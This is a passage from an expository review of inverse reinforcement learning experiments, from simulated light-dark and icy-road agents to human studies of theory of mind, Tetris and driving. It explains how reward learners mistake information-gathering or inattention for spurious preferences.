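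Straub and colleagues simulated 100 trips with c = 0 and σ = 0.2. The agent went towards the light first and then to the target. Its planner accounts for how uncertain the agent expects to be along the way, but the resulting steering rule depends only on the agent's best guess of its position, so the agent can't wait near the light until it is sure enough. Straub and colleagues suggest next trying planners that explicitly aim to reduce uncertainty, which would let an agent do this.

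### Two explanations of the same trips

Two learners then received the recorded positions and estimated p, c and σ. The baseline was a version of maximum-entropy IRL that assumes the agent knows its recorded position. A trip to the light is wasted effort for an agent that knows its position, and c is the only term in the formula that can offset that effort. The baseline found the target correctly but attributed the trips to a preference for the light's side of the room. As expected, it also got σ wrong, because σ doesn't affect the route in a model where the agent sees its position perfectly.

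Straub and colleagues' own method drops the assumption that the agent knows where it is. It starts from a guess at p, c and σ, and works out how an agent with those values would steer and how it would update its belief after each reading. The method has no access to the readings, so it can't calculate the belief directly and instead keeps a probability distribution over what the agent might believe. At each step it uses that distribution to predict the next position, compares the prediction with the recorded one, and revises the distribution. If the agent stops short of the target, for example, it probably believes it has arrived. The method then adjusts p, c and σ to make the recorded positions as probable as possible.

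On the same 100 trips, this method found the target and estimated c to be close to zero and σ to be close to 0.2, so it correctly attributed the detour to poor eyesight.

The simulations also included a planner that ignores its own uncertainty, as the baseline assumes agents do. With c at zero, this planner didn't move towards the light, and it finished with more scatter around the target. It visited the light only when a preference for the light was added. The baseline could therefore explain the detour only as a preference for the light.

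A robot with exact positioning that adopted the baseline's reward would keep visiting the light but gain nothing from the visits. Giving the original agent exact positioning would expose the error, just as telling the walker the side exposed it in the earlier example.

Belief tracking approximates each belief by a bell curve, which suits an agent that is unsure of its position by a unit or so. But the walker at the junction gives equal chances to two separate places, and Straub and colleagues expect inaccurate results for beliefs with more than one peak. The method might therefore fail in the example with the sign, even though it handles the one with the light.

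### How far the light-dark result goes

The baseline was also handicapped because it needs the agent's movement commands, and the record contains only positions. Straub and colleagues estimated each command by calculating what would have produced the recorded movement without noise, so the estimates count random movement as intended. In this task the noise is proportional to the command and averages zero, so the estimated commands scatter around the true ones with no bias towards the light. They are therefore unlikely to explain why the baseline infers a preference for it. In a separate task, where a simulated arm reaches for a target, the baseline's estimates of noise stayed poor even with the true commands. But Straub and colleagues describe no such check for the light-dark task, so we can't attribute the whole error to the missing beliefs.

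In the arm task and three others, including balancing a pole on a cart, the median error ranged from 93% to 382% of the true value for the baseline and from 11% to 41% for the belief-tracking method. These figures combine errors in estimating noise with errors in estimating the penalties for effort and speed, so they don't measure how often a method infers a preference that doesn't exist.

A larger light-dark test in the appendix gave more mixed results. Straub and colleagues drew 100 agents, with targets between −1 and 1 and values of c and σ between 0.01 and 1, and simulated 50 trips for each. The baseline again failed completely to estimate σ, while belief tracking recovered it fairly well. But the baseline estimated the target more accurately, and the two methods' estimates of c were comparable.

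The baseline estimates c as well as the other method does, which seems odd if it infers a false preference for the light. This may be because all 100 agents really had a substantial preference for it. Even at c = 0.01, the lowest value tested, an agent five units from the light incurs a penalty of 0.25 per step. Over 49 steps the total is 12.25, the same as the penalty for missing the target by 3.5 units. A false preference added to a true one of that size could easily go unnoticed. Straub and colleagues also found that adding a preference to an agent that already goes to the light for information barely changes its route, so c may be hard for any method to estimate from routes alone.

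The agent with no liking is simulated only with c = 0 and σ = 0.2. This proves that the misreading can happen, because the true c is known to be zero, but it doesn't show how often it happens or how the false liking grows with the agent's uncertainty. A direct test would hold c at zero and vary σ. With σ at zero, the agent has nothing to learn, and the baseline should find no liking. If the inferred liking then rose with σ, uncertainty would have to be the cause.

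### A driver who overlooks ice

The agent in the dark takes into account that it doesn't know its position, and goes where the readings are better. People also miss facts without realising it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers who fail to notice ice. The record includes the ice, as the walker's record included which side the goal was on, but the driver does nothing to find out about it.

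The setting is a small grid called DrivingWorld, with parked cars, traffic cones, patches of ice and a goal.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Move up one or two cells | −1 |
| Move diagonally left or right | −2 |
| Hit a traffic cone | −10 |
| Hit a parked car or a wall | −100, and the trip ends |
| Reach the goal | +100, and the trip ends |
| Drive on ice | No reward or penalty, but a 40% chance of slipping left or right |

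Before setting off, the driver chooses which objects to pay attention to, and then takes the best route on a road that contains only those objects. The probability of choosing a particular set is proportional to

exp( expected reward on the real road − number of objects in the set + bias ).

The driver therefore tends to notice what matters, with a penalty of 1 for each object noticed. The bias adds a fixed amount for each object of a given type. In the relevant experiment, this amount was −10 for each patch of ice, +10 for each cone and 0 for parked cars. Banerjee and colleagues compare such a bias to that of someone who learned to drive in southern California.

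When a patch of ice has a cone on either side, a slip in either direction hits a cone, so crossing the ice loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average. Noticing the ice can save the driver at most 4, while the penalty of 1 and the bias of 10 both count against noticing it. The odds of noticing are therefore at best exp(4 − 1 − 10), or about 1 to 1,100. The bias for cones is +10, so the driver almost always notices them and steers carefully between them, straight over the ice.

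If there are parked cars on either side instead, a slip loses the driver 100 for the crash and another 100 for not reaching the goal, so crossing the ice loses 0.4 × 200 = 80 on average. This outweighs 11, so the driver notices. If the bias were −100, however, even 80 wouldn't be enough. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate an example in which a driver with a bias of −10 crosses one patch of ice and avoids another, while a driver with a bias of −100 crosses both and risks hitting parked cars.

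### A bonus for driving on ice

Banerjee and colleagues recorded 100 trips by the driver with the bias of −10, on a road with two patches of ice between cones. They gave the trips to an IRL learner that assumed the driver had seen everything. To make the job easier than usual, they also gave the learner the true rewards for cones, parked cars and the goal. The learner could add a bonus for driving on any ice and another for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust the temperature, the share of moves made completely at random, and the discount factor.

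For a driver who knows about the ice between the cones, crossing it reduces the reward by 4 on average. The unaware driver treats it as ordinary road. A bonus of 4 for crossing would offset the average loss, so we should expect the spurious reward to be roughly that size. An autonomous car that adopted this reward would see the ice but value the gap the same as ordinary road, and it would slip into a cone on 40% of its crossings. With a larger bonus, it would prefer the ice to a clear lane.

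The best-fitting model reproduced the driver's behavior poorly. The real driver crossed the two patches about equally often, while the model crossed one and largely avoided the other. The model also drove much more randomly and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

A small calculation with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose that the two patches lie on alternative routes, and that a slip at the second patch also costs 5 in extra steering afterwards. An informed driver then loses 4 on average at the first patch and 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 6 at the second. The unaware driver sees no ice and uses each route half the time. If the learner adds a bonus b for ice between cones, the patches are worth b − 4 and b − 6, and the log-odds between them are

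(b − 4) − (b − 6) = 2.

The bonus cancels, so whatever its size, the model takes the first route 88% of the time at temperature 1. The learner can even out the routes only by raising the temperature, and a split of 60 to 40 needs a temperature of 2/ln(0.6/0.4) = 4.93. At that temperature, the driver's odds of making a mistake that lowers the reward by 10, such as hitting an avoidable cone, are about 1 to 8, compared with 1 to 22,000 at temperature 1. The learner can therefore explain a driver who doesn't distinguish between two patches of ice only by modeling the driver as more careless in every decision.

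Banerjee and colleagues measured fit by the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model makes the recorded trips more probable. They compared three increasingly flexible versions of IRL with two reference models. A model with the true reward and adjustable noise gave an upper limit, and a model of the driver's attention gave a lower limit. Even the most flexible IRL version had "limited ability to capture the data".

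A different reward could still fit the driver's behavior. In the invented example, separate bonuses of 4 and 6 would reproduce the driver's choice of route perfectly at temperature 1. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, a learner that can set a separate reward for each state and action could fit nearly any policy. This learner fit poorly because it had only a few numbers to adjust. The poor fit is useful because it is a sign that something in the model is wrong. A learner with a separate reward for every cell could have fit well while treating the driver's inattention as a long list of likes and dislikes.

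Even that learner would fail to capture one part of the behaviour. The driver chooses what to notice once, at the start of the trip. If it notices the ice on some trips and misses it on others, its early moves reveal whether it noticed the ice on that trip. A policy with one set of probabilities per cell can't represent this, just as it couldn't represent a walker who had already read the sign.

Pointing the ice out to the driver would test the bonus directly. The previously unaware driver would then go round the ice wherever the risk outweighed the detour, while a driver who really valued it at 4 would carry on as before. A patch of ice in an empty stretch of road could also test the bonus, at least if it applies to ice in general. The unaware driver would cross the patch only when it was on the way, while a driver who valued ice at 4 would make two extra diagonal moves to reach it.

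### Estimating attention when the reward is given

The attention model fitted best partly because it had generated the trips, an advantage no learner has with real people. Banerjee and colleagues therefore treat its score as a limit on how good a fit can be. To find out how much behaviour reveals about attention, they simulated 1,000 drivers with biases between −50 and +50 for each type of object. Each driver made 125 trips, five on each of 25 roads. The biases for ice and cones were fairly easy to recover, but the bias for parked cars wasn't.

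This happens because a driver who doesn't notice a parked car in their path loses 200 in reward, counting the lost goal. Even a bias of −50 can't outweigh that, so all the drivers notice the car and avoid it, and they drive the same way despite their different biases. Attention is easiest to infer from behaviour when the stakes are moderate.

In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues used ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, taken from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They simulated 215 drivers, each with a different tendency to watch vehicles according to their direction and movement. On each trip a driver could see only one other vehicle. In one scene, a driver that saw only a car behind it headed straight for its goal and crashed. The method reliably recovered these tendencies from 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. The surrounding cars followed their recorded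 human routes, but the 215 drivers were simulated, so their true tendencies were known.

In all of these experiments, the attention-aware method was given the true reward and had to estimate attention, while IRL had to estimate a reward and assumed perfect attention. A learner watching a real driver knows neither the reward nor the driver's attention. It would face the graduate student's problem again, because a person who drives over ice may not have noticed it or may not mind it. Banerjee and colleagues leave estimating both together to future work.

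### An expert that sees too much

In the light and ice experiments, the record contains something the demonstrator doesn't know. LEAD, a December 2025 driving project by Nguyen and colleagues, has the opposite mismatch: its expert program reacts to road users that the student network's sensors miss, as in the pedestrian crossing example.

Nguyen and colleagues removed this advantage piece by piece. Their modified expert ignores road users outside the student's camera view, which they adjust for weather and time of day, and considers only the traffic lights within it. Speed-limit signs are often out of sight, so the expert drives no faster than the limit or the usual pace of nearby traffic, whichever is lower.

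Other changes made the expert more cautious, because the original had more precise data on other vehicles' speeds and accelerations than any student could have. The modified expert brakes near visible hazards even if it doesn't predict a collision, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns across traffic.

They then trained the same student model on the same amount of data from each expert. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction.

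| Benchmark | Routes | Student of the original expert | Student of the modified expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2 | 36 of about 2 km | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 34.1 ± 1.5 |
| Bench2Drive | 220 of about 150 m | 83.6 ± 0.3 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |

Each figure is an average over three training runs. The gain on the long routes is large compared with the variation between runs. The gain on the short routes is small, but so is the variation between runs. Penalties multiply, so a student that makes the same mistake repeatedly loses far more over 2 km than over 150 m.

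Because visibility and caution changed together, we can't separate their effects using the students' scores, but the experts' scores suggest that caution mattered. On the long routes both experts scored 73, but the modified one completed 93% of the distance instead of 100%, so it must have incurred fewer penalties. On the short routes it finished 96.6% of trips without an infraction, compared with 92.3% for the original. Its student was therefore copying a driver that both saw less and committed fewer infractions. Training students on two more experts, one with only the visibility changes and one with only the caution changes, would show how much each contributed.

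The modified expert also closed only part of the gap, since the student's 34.1 on the long routes is still far below the expert's 73. Some of the remaining gap arose because the expert knew its whole route, while the student received a single point to aim for. Here Nguyen and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave the student more information. A change to the network had already raised the student's score on the long routes to 40.7. Giving the student three points to aim for instead of one raised that score to 42.1, and raised its score on the short routes from 87.3 to 89.3.

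The student in LEAD only copies actions, and the expert follows rules, so there is no written reward to compare with an inferred one. The crossing calculation predicts that fully observed IRL, if given the expert's trips, would penalise places where hidden pedestrians tend to appear, and that the penalty would shrink once the expert stopped reacting to the pedestrians. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this. They also leave open whether their approach works with human demonstrations or real driving.

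### What the three designs can establish

| Experiment | Mismatch | What the learner estimated | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-dark | The record holds the agent's exact position, and the agent doesn't know it | Target, liking for the light, noise in the readings | The baseline relied on estimated commands |
| Overlooked ice | The record holds the ice, and the driver misses it | Bonuses for ice, randomness, discount factor | The rival model had generated the data |
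| LEAD | The expert uses facts that the student's sensors miss | Actions only | The expert became more cautious |

Only the light-dark experiment shows a learner inferring a nonexistent preference to explain a search for information, which is the error in the sign and window examples. The true preference is exactly zero, so the error can't be a matter of interpretation. The ice experiment shows that inattention can also make a reward learner fail, but it doesn't test information-gathering, because the driver never tries to find anything out. LEAD has by far the most realistic driving but the weakest connection to reward inference. Its scores show that changing what an expert knows and how carefully it drives can affect how well a student copies it.

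Someone who didn't know the true reward would also find the error harder to notice in the light experiment than in the ice experiment. The false liking for the light explains the trips sensibly, with the right target and a plausible reason for the detour, so an analyst would have little cause to doubt it. The bonus for ice produces a driver who swerves about and sometimes misses the goal, and anyone who compared the model's trips with the recorded ones would see the problem. A bad fit is therefore good evidence that the learner has misunderstood something, but we can't rely on a good fit to show that the inferred reward is true.

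The successes in these experiments deserve more caution than the failures. A single agent that does not like the light is enough to prove that a standard learner can wrongly infer that it does. But the successful methods were tested on agents that matched their assumptions. Belief tracking recovered the true reward from an agent that planned and updated its beliefs with the same approximations the learner used, and the attention model recovered biases from simulated drivers that chose what to notice using the model's own formula. A person who misjudges how bad the light is, or who notices the ice halfway across, fits neither model.

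## Experiments with people

People constantly infer what others want from what they do, and rarely assume that the other person knows everything. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds the door locked. Most of us would say that Harold wants a book and wrongly thought the library was open. But he might instead have been fairly sure it was closed and needed the book badly enough to try anyway.

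We can't tell which it was from the walk alone. Suppose the effort of the walk is 6 (an invented number), the book is worth r to Harold in the same units, and Harold thinks the library is open with probability p. Harold sets out if p × r is greater than 6, so the book has to be worth more than about 6.7 if p is 0.9, and more than 60 if p is 0.1. Fully observed IRL sets p to zero, so no value for the book can explain the walk, and Harold seems to want the walk itself, like the person at the closed cafe.

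### A student looks behind a building

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested how people handle such cases. They made short animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus visited by three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but with only two parking spots. In one, the student leaves the office and can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and turns back to eat at the Korean one.

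Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected, before setting off, to find in the far spot. For this route they put Mexican food first, Korean second and Lebanese last, and judged that the student had probably expected the Mexican truck, which never appears in the animation.

Baker and colleagues produced 78 animations by varying the buildings, the starting point, the route and the trucks present. They set aside five in which no combination of beliefs and tastes made the route sensible, which left 73. Their full model is a POMDP run in reverse. For each of many combinations of initial beliefs and tastes, it computes how a student would walk, and it gives more weight to the combinations that predict the actual route. They compared it with three simpler models. One assumes that the student knows where every truck is, one assumes that the student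 does not mind how far they walk, and one uses only cues such as movement towards a truck, without modelling the student's mind.

| Model | Correlation with people's ratings of desire | Correlation with people's ratings of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model in the second row is fully observed IRL with rewards for trucks only. Suppose the student has to walk six steps past the Korean truck to see the far spot, and each step has a reward of −1. (These distances are also invented.) A student who then turns back and eats Korean food has taken 12 unnecessary steps. At temperature 1, the odds of this route against stopping at the Korean truck the first time are e⁻¹², or about 1 in 160,000. Changing the truck rewards doesn't change these odds, because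 both routes end with the same meal. A strong taste for Lebanese food would explain why the student walked on, but it would make turning back a mistake.

The model therefore has to treat the detour as noise. It can infer from the meal that the student prefers Korean food to Lebanese, but it learns nothing about Mexican food, because it assumes the student knows the Mexican truck is away and so can't be walking towards it. Its estimate for Mexican food stays at the starting average, so it should rank Korean first, Mexican second and Lebanese last. A lunch assistant that used this ranking would recommend the Korean truck even when the Mexican truck was there.

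If the learner could also assign rewards to places, it would repeat the error it made at the sign. If the student checked the far spot on 95 out of 100 such days, the learner would infer a reward of 12 + ln 19 = 14.94 for standing at the corner of the building. Sending the student a list of the day's trucks each morning would expose both errors. The student would stop at the Korean truck straight away if the list had only the Korean and Lebanese trucks, and would walk past it without hesitating if the list included the Mexican truck.

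Despite these failures, the model reaches a correlation of 0.72 for desire. In many of the animations the student just walks to a truck and eats, and in those the assumption of full knowledge causes little error. The correlation for belief is near zero because the model always gives the student a correct belief, while the raters often thought the student was mistaken. In the 2011 paper, which counted only completed routes, Baker and colleagues found correlations of 0.67 for desire and 0.11 for belief under the same assumption.

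The correlation of 0.91 is a little less impressive than it looks, because the animations fall into seven basic types and people's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions had almost no relation to those ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). So the model got seven broad patterns right, which is a weaker result than getting 73 separate cases right. The movement cues also predicted beliefs about as well as the full model, although they needed ten fitted weights and did worst of all on desire.

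A more basic limitation is that the student is a triangle on a screen and has no tastes, so the experiment can show what people infer but not that they are right.

### Working out what the walker saw

In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues hid the food from the raters instead of from the walker. They showed 176 people 19 routes and asked where three food carts stood. The raters knew that the walker preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the first two carts might be closed.

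On one route, the walker looks at the north spot, goes far enough to see the west spot, and returns to eat in the north. The north spot can't hold an open Afghani cart, or the walker would have stayed. If the west spot held the Colombian cart, the walker's least favourite, the Burmese cart would be in the north and the Afghani cart out of sight in the east, and the walker would have gone on to look for it. So the Burmese cart must be in the north and the Afghani cart in the west, closed. Most raters reached the same answer. Across all the routes, the full model had a correlation of 0.91 with the raters' judgements, compared with 0.63 for the model that assumes full knowledge.

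This resembles the pedestrian crossing problem, where the driver sees the child but the log doesn't record the child. People can infer a fact they can't observe from someone's movements. But the experimenters had told these raters what the walker liked. A reward learner has to infer both the preferences and the missing fact from the same movements, and Harold's walk shows how easily it can mistake one for the other.

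### The closed noodle shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman asked people about a case much like the closed cafe in Steinhardt and Evans's essay. A small map shows two doughnut shops, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Someone takes a long route past the noodle shop and ends up at the vegetarian cafe. The direct route would have gone past a doughnut shop.

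The first experiment had 120 participants across two versions of the map. Participants knew that the person had accurate information about the restaurants. They had also seen the person go to the vegetarian cafe twice before. They rated wanting to avoid the temptation of doughnuts as the best explanation of the person's long route.

In the second experiment, the noodle shop was closed, and the 40 people who saw this route weren't told what the person knew. They wrote their own explanations, citing false beliefs and plain preferences more often than resisting temptation. One participant wrote that the person had headed for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe. The route was the same in both experiments, so the observers' assumptions about what the person knew probably accounted for much of the difference. However, the second group also hadn't seen the earlier trips.

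Evans and colleagues then gave the same routes to an algorithm that treats the person's preferences, beliefs, susceptibility to temptation and carelessness as unknown, and infers them together. If the person was confident that the noodle shop was open, the route is most plausible when they like noodles a lot, but if they thought it was closed, how much they like noodles makes no difference. The algorithm assigns a probability to each possible combination, and its three leading explanations were the same as people's.

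I put less weight on the third experiment. Fifty people saw someone choose doughnuts on two trips and the vegetarian cafe on one, and 54% inferred that the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points, so an even split is within the margin. The algorithm gave a preference for the cafe a probability of 59%. The result is evidence that many people don't just count choices, but it doesn't show that they agree on an alternative. The experiment also concerns temptation rather than missing knowledge.

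All of these experiments use human judgement as the standard. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for later work. Baker and colleagues warn that people may assume too much rationality in others. If so, a learner that matched human observers perfectly would make the same mistake.

### Telling learning from doing

The observers in the experiments so far had a map and could work out what each person was able to see. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, gave observers much less information. They filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to find out either how many objects were inside or what shape they were. Other people then watched two silent videos of the same volunteer and judged which one showed the volunteer trying to learn the number of objects and which the shape, so guessing would be right half the time.

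In the first experiment, 100 observers were right 76.2% of the time. But the box held coins in one round and a single large solid in the other, so the observers might have been responding to the difference in contents. In a later version the box always held the same 20 small cubes, though the volunteers didn't know this, and accuracy was 63.7%. Accuracy was the same when observers got only two sentences of instructions. In a version with harder questions, observers could tell what volunteers wanted to know even when the volunteers answered incorrectly.

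These experiments test whether people can tell which fact someone is after, but for reward inference it is more useful to know whether they can tell that someone is after a fact at all. *Learning or doing?* (Croom, Zhou and Firestone, 2024) tested this with 216 videos. Some volunteers shook the box to learn the number, shape or size of the objects inside, while others shook it to shuffle the objects, make them collide or make them jump. One hundred observers could tell the learners from the doers, including those who had no description of the particular tasks. *Learning looks different from doing* adds that when observers had to name the exact task, they tended to confuse one kind of learning with another, or one kind of doing with another.

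The way a person moves can reveal that they are looking for information, but most records are not detailed enough to show this. For example, a log might contain only "shook the box".

The cue is also weak. A judgement that is right 63.7% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of the correct answer by 0.637/0.363, or about 1.8. If the walker at the junction is instead told where the goal is and then walks directly to it twice, the odds against the walker liking the sign are multiplied by about 400. It is therefore better, where possible, to change what a person knows than to study how they move.

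Even young children consider how hard information is to get when they judge why someone seeks it or doesn't. Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger (*In Pursuit of Knowledge*) tested 144 four- and five-year-olds. The children judged that someone who turned down information that was easy to get must already have known the answer, and that someone who went to more trouble for it must have wanted it more. A learner that assumes full observability would infer from the refusal that the person had no interest in looking. The children's inference leaves open that the same person would look on another day if they didn't know the answer.

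### Wasted moves in Tetris

The student in the food-truck experiment lacked a fact, but players of the video game Tetris often have all the facts in front of them and still need to work out what follows. Shapes fall from the top of the screen, and the player turns each one and slides it sideways to fill gaps in the rows below. One key press turns the shape 90 degrees, always in the same direction.

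Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded Tetris players' key presses. A shape with four orientations should need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns with equal probability, an average of 1.5. Players made more turns than expected for every type of shape. They often started turning a shape within about half a second of its appearance, and sometimes within a tenth of a second, before it was fully on the screen.

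Some of these early turns help players identify a new shape. The shape appears one row at a time, and turning it can reveal the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players turned a shape more often when its visible part could have belonged to several shapes that start in that column. When the column settled which shape it was, they turned it no more often than an unambiguous shape. They evidently used the columns, although none of them reported noticing that shapes start in different ones.

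Other turns seem to save mental effort. To judge whether a shape will fit, a player can imagine it turned or turn it on the screen. Kirsh and Maglio estimate that imagining a 90-degree turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, while turning the shape with a key press can take as little as 100. The estimate comes from a pilot study with only three players, but the gap is large enough that a key press would still be faster even if the estimate were quite inaccurate.

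A fully observed learner has the shape, its orientation and the board in its record, and assumes that the player has already found the best place for the shape. Suppose that a key press costs 1, and that on 60% of shapes a player makes one full extra turn of four key presses, which leaves the shape exactly as it was. (These numbers are invented.) With r as the reward for each press, the log-odds give

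4 × (r − 1) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so r = 1.10.

The true value is 0. A program that finds the best placement instantly and uses this reward gains 0.10 from every extra press, so it spins each shape for as long as it can. At the game's opening speed, a shape takes about six seconds to fall down an empty screen, enough time for 60 turns.

Modelling what the demonstrator believed, the remedy in the earlier examples, would help with the early turns, when the player doesn't yet know what the shape is. It wouldn't help with the later ones, because in a POMDP the decision-maker immediately works out everything that follows from what they have seen. Once the whole shape is visible, turning it gives such a player no new information, so the learner again has to infer a liking for turning. Kirsh and Maglio propose including the player's state of information in the description of the situation, so that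 a full turn no longer leads back to the starting situation. To use this idea, a learner would need a model of how the player thinks, including how long they take to imagine a turn.

Before dropping a shape from high up, players sometimes slid it to the side wall and back, apparently to count the columns, and this habit is hard to explain in any other way. They did this on about 1% of drops. If the trip takes six key presses, the learner infers a reward of 6 + ln(0.01/0.99) = 1.40 for touching the wall. But players did it mostly on high drops, where a mistake was likely. Experts dropped shapes from an average of 15.7 squares above the landing place, and from 20.1 squares when they had first gone to the wall. For intermediate players the figures were 13.2 and 19.0. A fixed reward for touching the wall can't produce this pattern, just as a fixed reward for looking through the window couldn't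 change with the risk at the machine.

The extra turns are open to more doubt, because players might start turning a shape towards one place and then change their minds. Kirsh and Maglio reply that this can't explain turns made before the shape is recognisable. They also argue that correcting a false start takes up to three more key presses, so good players should learn to wait.

Researchers also disagree about whether such moves become more common with practice. The usual claim was that they do, but Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, report the opposite. If they are right, a learner could give more weight to a player's later games, when less of the behaviour is there to help the player think. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse one such setting, in which the demonstrator starts out making poor choices and gradually approaches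 the softmax policy for their true reward. If the moves instead increase with practice, the later games would be more misleading.

A more direct test would display each new shape in all four orientations beside the board. Players who turn shapes to see them would then have less reason to, while players who enjoy spinning them would keep spinning them.

### When people want to know for its own sake

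One objection is that the reward for looking may be real, since some people and animals give something up for information they cannot use. People want to know how a match ended, or what the other envelope contained. If the worker at the window is curious about who is in the machine, a learner that infers some reward for looking isn't entirely wrong.

To show that someone values information for itself, an experiment has to remove every practical use for it. Suppose a coin toss has already decided whether a volunteer wins 10, and the volunteer will hear the result in a minute but can pay 1 to hear it now. The volunteer has no decision left to make with the result, so the value of information is zero. The result will arrive anyway, so paying can't be a way to secure the prize. The wait also has to be short, or the volunteer could use the early news to make plans.

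A volunteer who sometimes pays to learn a result early may not be curious about it. At temperature 1 and a price of 1, a volunteer with no interest in the result would still pay by mistake on 27% of trials. A good control offers, at the same price, a signal that looks the same but reveals nothing. If the volunteer buys the real result half the time and the empty signal 27% of the time, then finding out early is worth 1 + ln(0.5/0.5) = 1, and the empty signal is worth nothing.

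A reward for satisfying curiosity would be real, but it isn't the one that fully observed IRL infers. Curiosity is about something a person doesn't know, whereas fully observed IRL attaches the reward to a place, such as the window or the sign. The model in the light-dark experiment allows for a liking for the light itself as well as a need for information, but that liking is also attached to a place.

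The tests from the earlier examples need an addition because they don't separate the worker's curiosity from her practical need to know. Telling her whether the machine is empty satisfies both, and covering the window frustrates both. The added test has to make the information useless while she still lacks it. For example, the site manager could leave the window clear but lock the machine off for the day, so that she can't start it whatever she sees.

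Suppose she values finding out whether someone is inside at 1, apart from its practical use. Looking is then worth 9.5 instead of 8.5, and her usual rate of 99% implies a temperature of 9.5/ln 99 = 2.07.

| Change | Looks, if she only needs the information | Looks, if she is also curious | Looks, if she likes looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Reliable lamp shows if anyone is inside | 37% | 38% | 99% |
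| Machine locked off, no lamp | 37% | 50% | 99% |

A few attempts with the machine locked off would rule out the learned liking of 5.60. Separating curiosity from ordinary lapses would take about a hundred, because 37% and 50% are close. A robot with a camera feed could ignore the difference between curiosity and lapses, since it already has the information she is curious about. The difference would matter to an assistant that serves the worker herself, because she might still like to know who is inside when the machine is locked off.

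## Records of real driving and medical care

Straub and colleagues knew their simulated agent's reward because they set it. We don't know the true reward of a real driver or doctor, so we can suspect that a reward inferred from field records is spurious, but we can seldom prove it. Usually the best we can do is check the missing fact, for example by going to see whether a gate is locked.

### Slowing before a blind corner

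On a residential street, a pedestrian can step out too close to a car for automatic emergency braking to stop it in time. Good drivers slow down before anyone is visible. Shimosaka, Kaneko and Nishi (2014), in *Modeling risk anticipation and defensive driving on residential roads*, used IRL to learn this habit from expert drivers' data on about 20 km of real streets. Their reward function has features for corners, barrier lines and speed limits, so IRL has to account for early braking through those features.

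Few drivers dislike corners in themselves. Shimosaka and colleagues describe the features as risk factors, and a penalty at a corner is best understood as a summary of danger, which is the chance that someone steps out multiplied by how bad it would be to hit them.

The driver could see the child at the pedestrian crossing, but at a blind corner she can't see whether anyone is there, and the log doesn't record it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone steps out on 1 pass in 1,000, hitting them carries a penalty of 5,000, and slowing down carries a penalty of 1 and prevents the collision. Driving on at normal speed then loses 5 on average, so at temperature 1 the driver slows with log-odds of 4, or on 98% of passes. A learner given the penalty for slowing infers a penalty of 1 + 4 = 5 for taking the corner at speed, which is exactly the average loss. The two match because the driver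 has no information that the log lacks. At the crossing she had such information, and the learned penalty was 0.70 when the average was 20.

A car that adopts this penalty will correctly slow at the corner, but like the penalty at the pothole, this one goes wrong when the danger changes. If a playground opens on a straight stretch and creates a risk of 1 in 1,000 there, the car drives past at full speed and loses 5 on average, where slowing would lose 1. Nobody could detect this mistake from the record, because no driver in it passed that playground. Rawat and Rust give changes like this, which have no close precedent in the data, as a reason for economists to infer preferences instead of just summarising behaviour.

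A mirror opposite the corner would show which explanation is right. A driver who slows because someone might be there could see in the mirror that the pavement is empty and keep her speed, while a driver who dislikes the corner itself would still slow. Anyone turning at the corner has to slow for the bend, so the comparison should use only drivers who go straight on.

### Looking round the corner

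*Modeling Eye-Gaze Behavior of Electric Wheelchair Drivers via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Maekawa, Akai et al., 2020) applies maximum-entropy IRL to where wheelchair drivers look. Looking is a way of gathering information, so the study shows what happens when a learner fits a reward to real information-gathering behaviour.

Ten students who had never driven an electric wheelchair each completed 29 laps of an indoor course with four rows of pylons and a blind corner on either side. On laps 6, 12, 18 and 24, an assistant ran out in front of them from one of the corners. The learner's state contained the wheelchair's position, the vertical angle of the driver's gaze and the time step, but not what the driver expected to find at the corners. Maekawa and colleagues fitted one reward to laps 1 to 5 and another to laps 25 to 29. The second reward put more weight on looking at the blind corners,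 which they explain as preparation for a pedestrian running out.

The students are unlikely to have started liking corners more, or caring more about hitting people, in 24 laps. They had learned that somebody might be there, so the weight probably reflects that belief. Practice could also explain the increase, since a driver who no longer struggles with the pylons has more time to look up. A second group could drive the same 29 laps with nobody running out, to show how much practice contributes.

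The difference is small, with both weights between 0.065 and 0.085. The fitting rule also multiplies each weight by a positive number at every step, so a weight cannot change sign. The method could therefore measure how strongly the drivers were drawn to look at the corners but could not have found an aversion to looking at them.

Maekawa and colleagues want to use the model to show novices where to look. The false reward does no harm there, because a novice can't see round the corner either. But a robot wheelchair that received a feed from cameras in the corridor would keep turning its own camera towards corners that the feed already showed were empty.

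### A parked van that may hide someone

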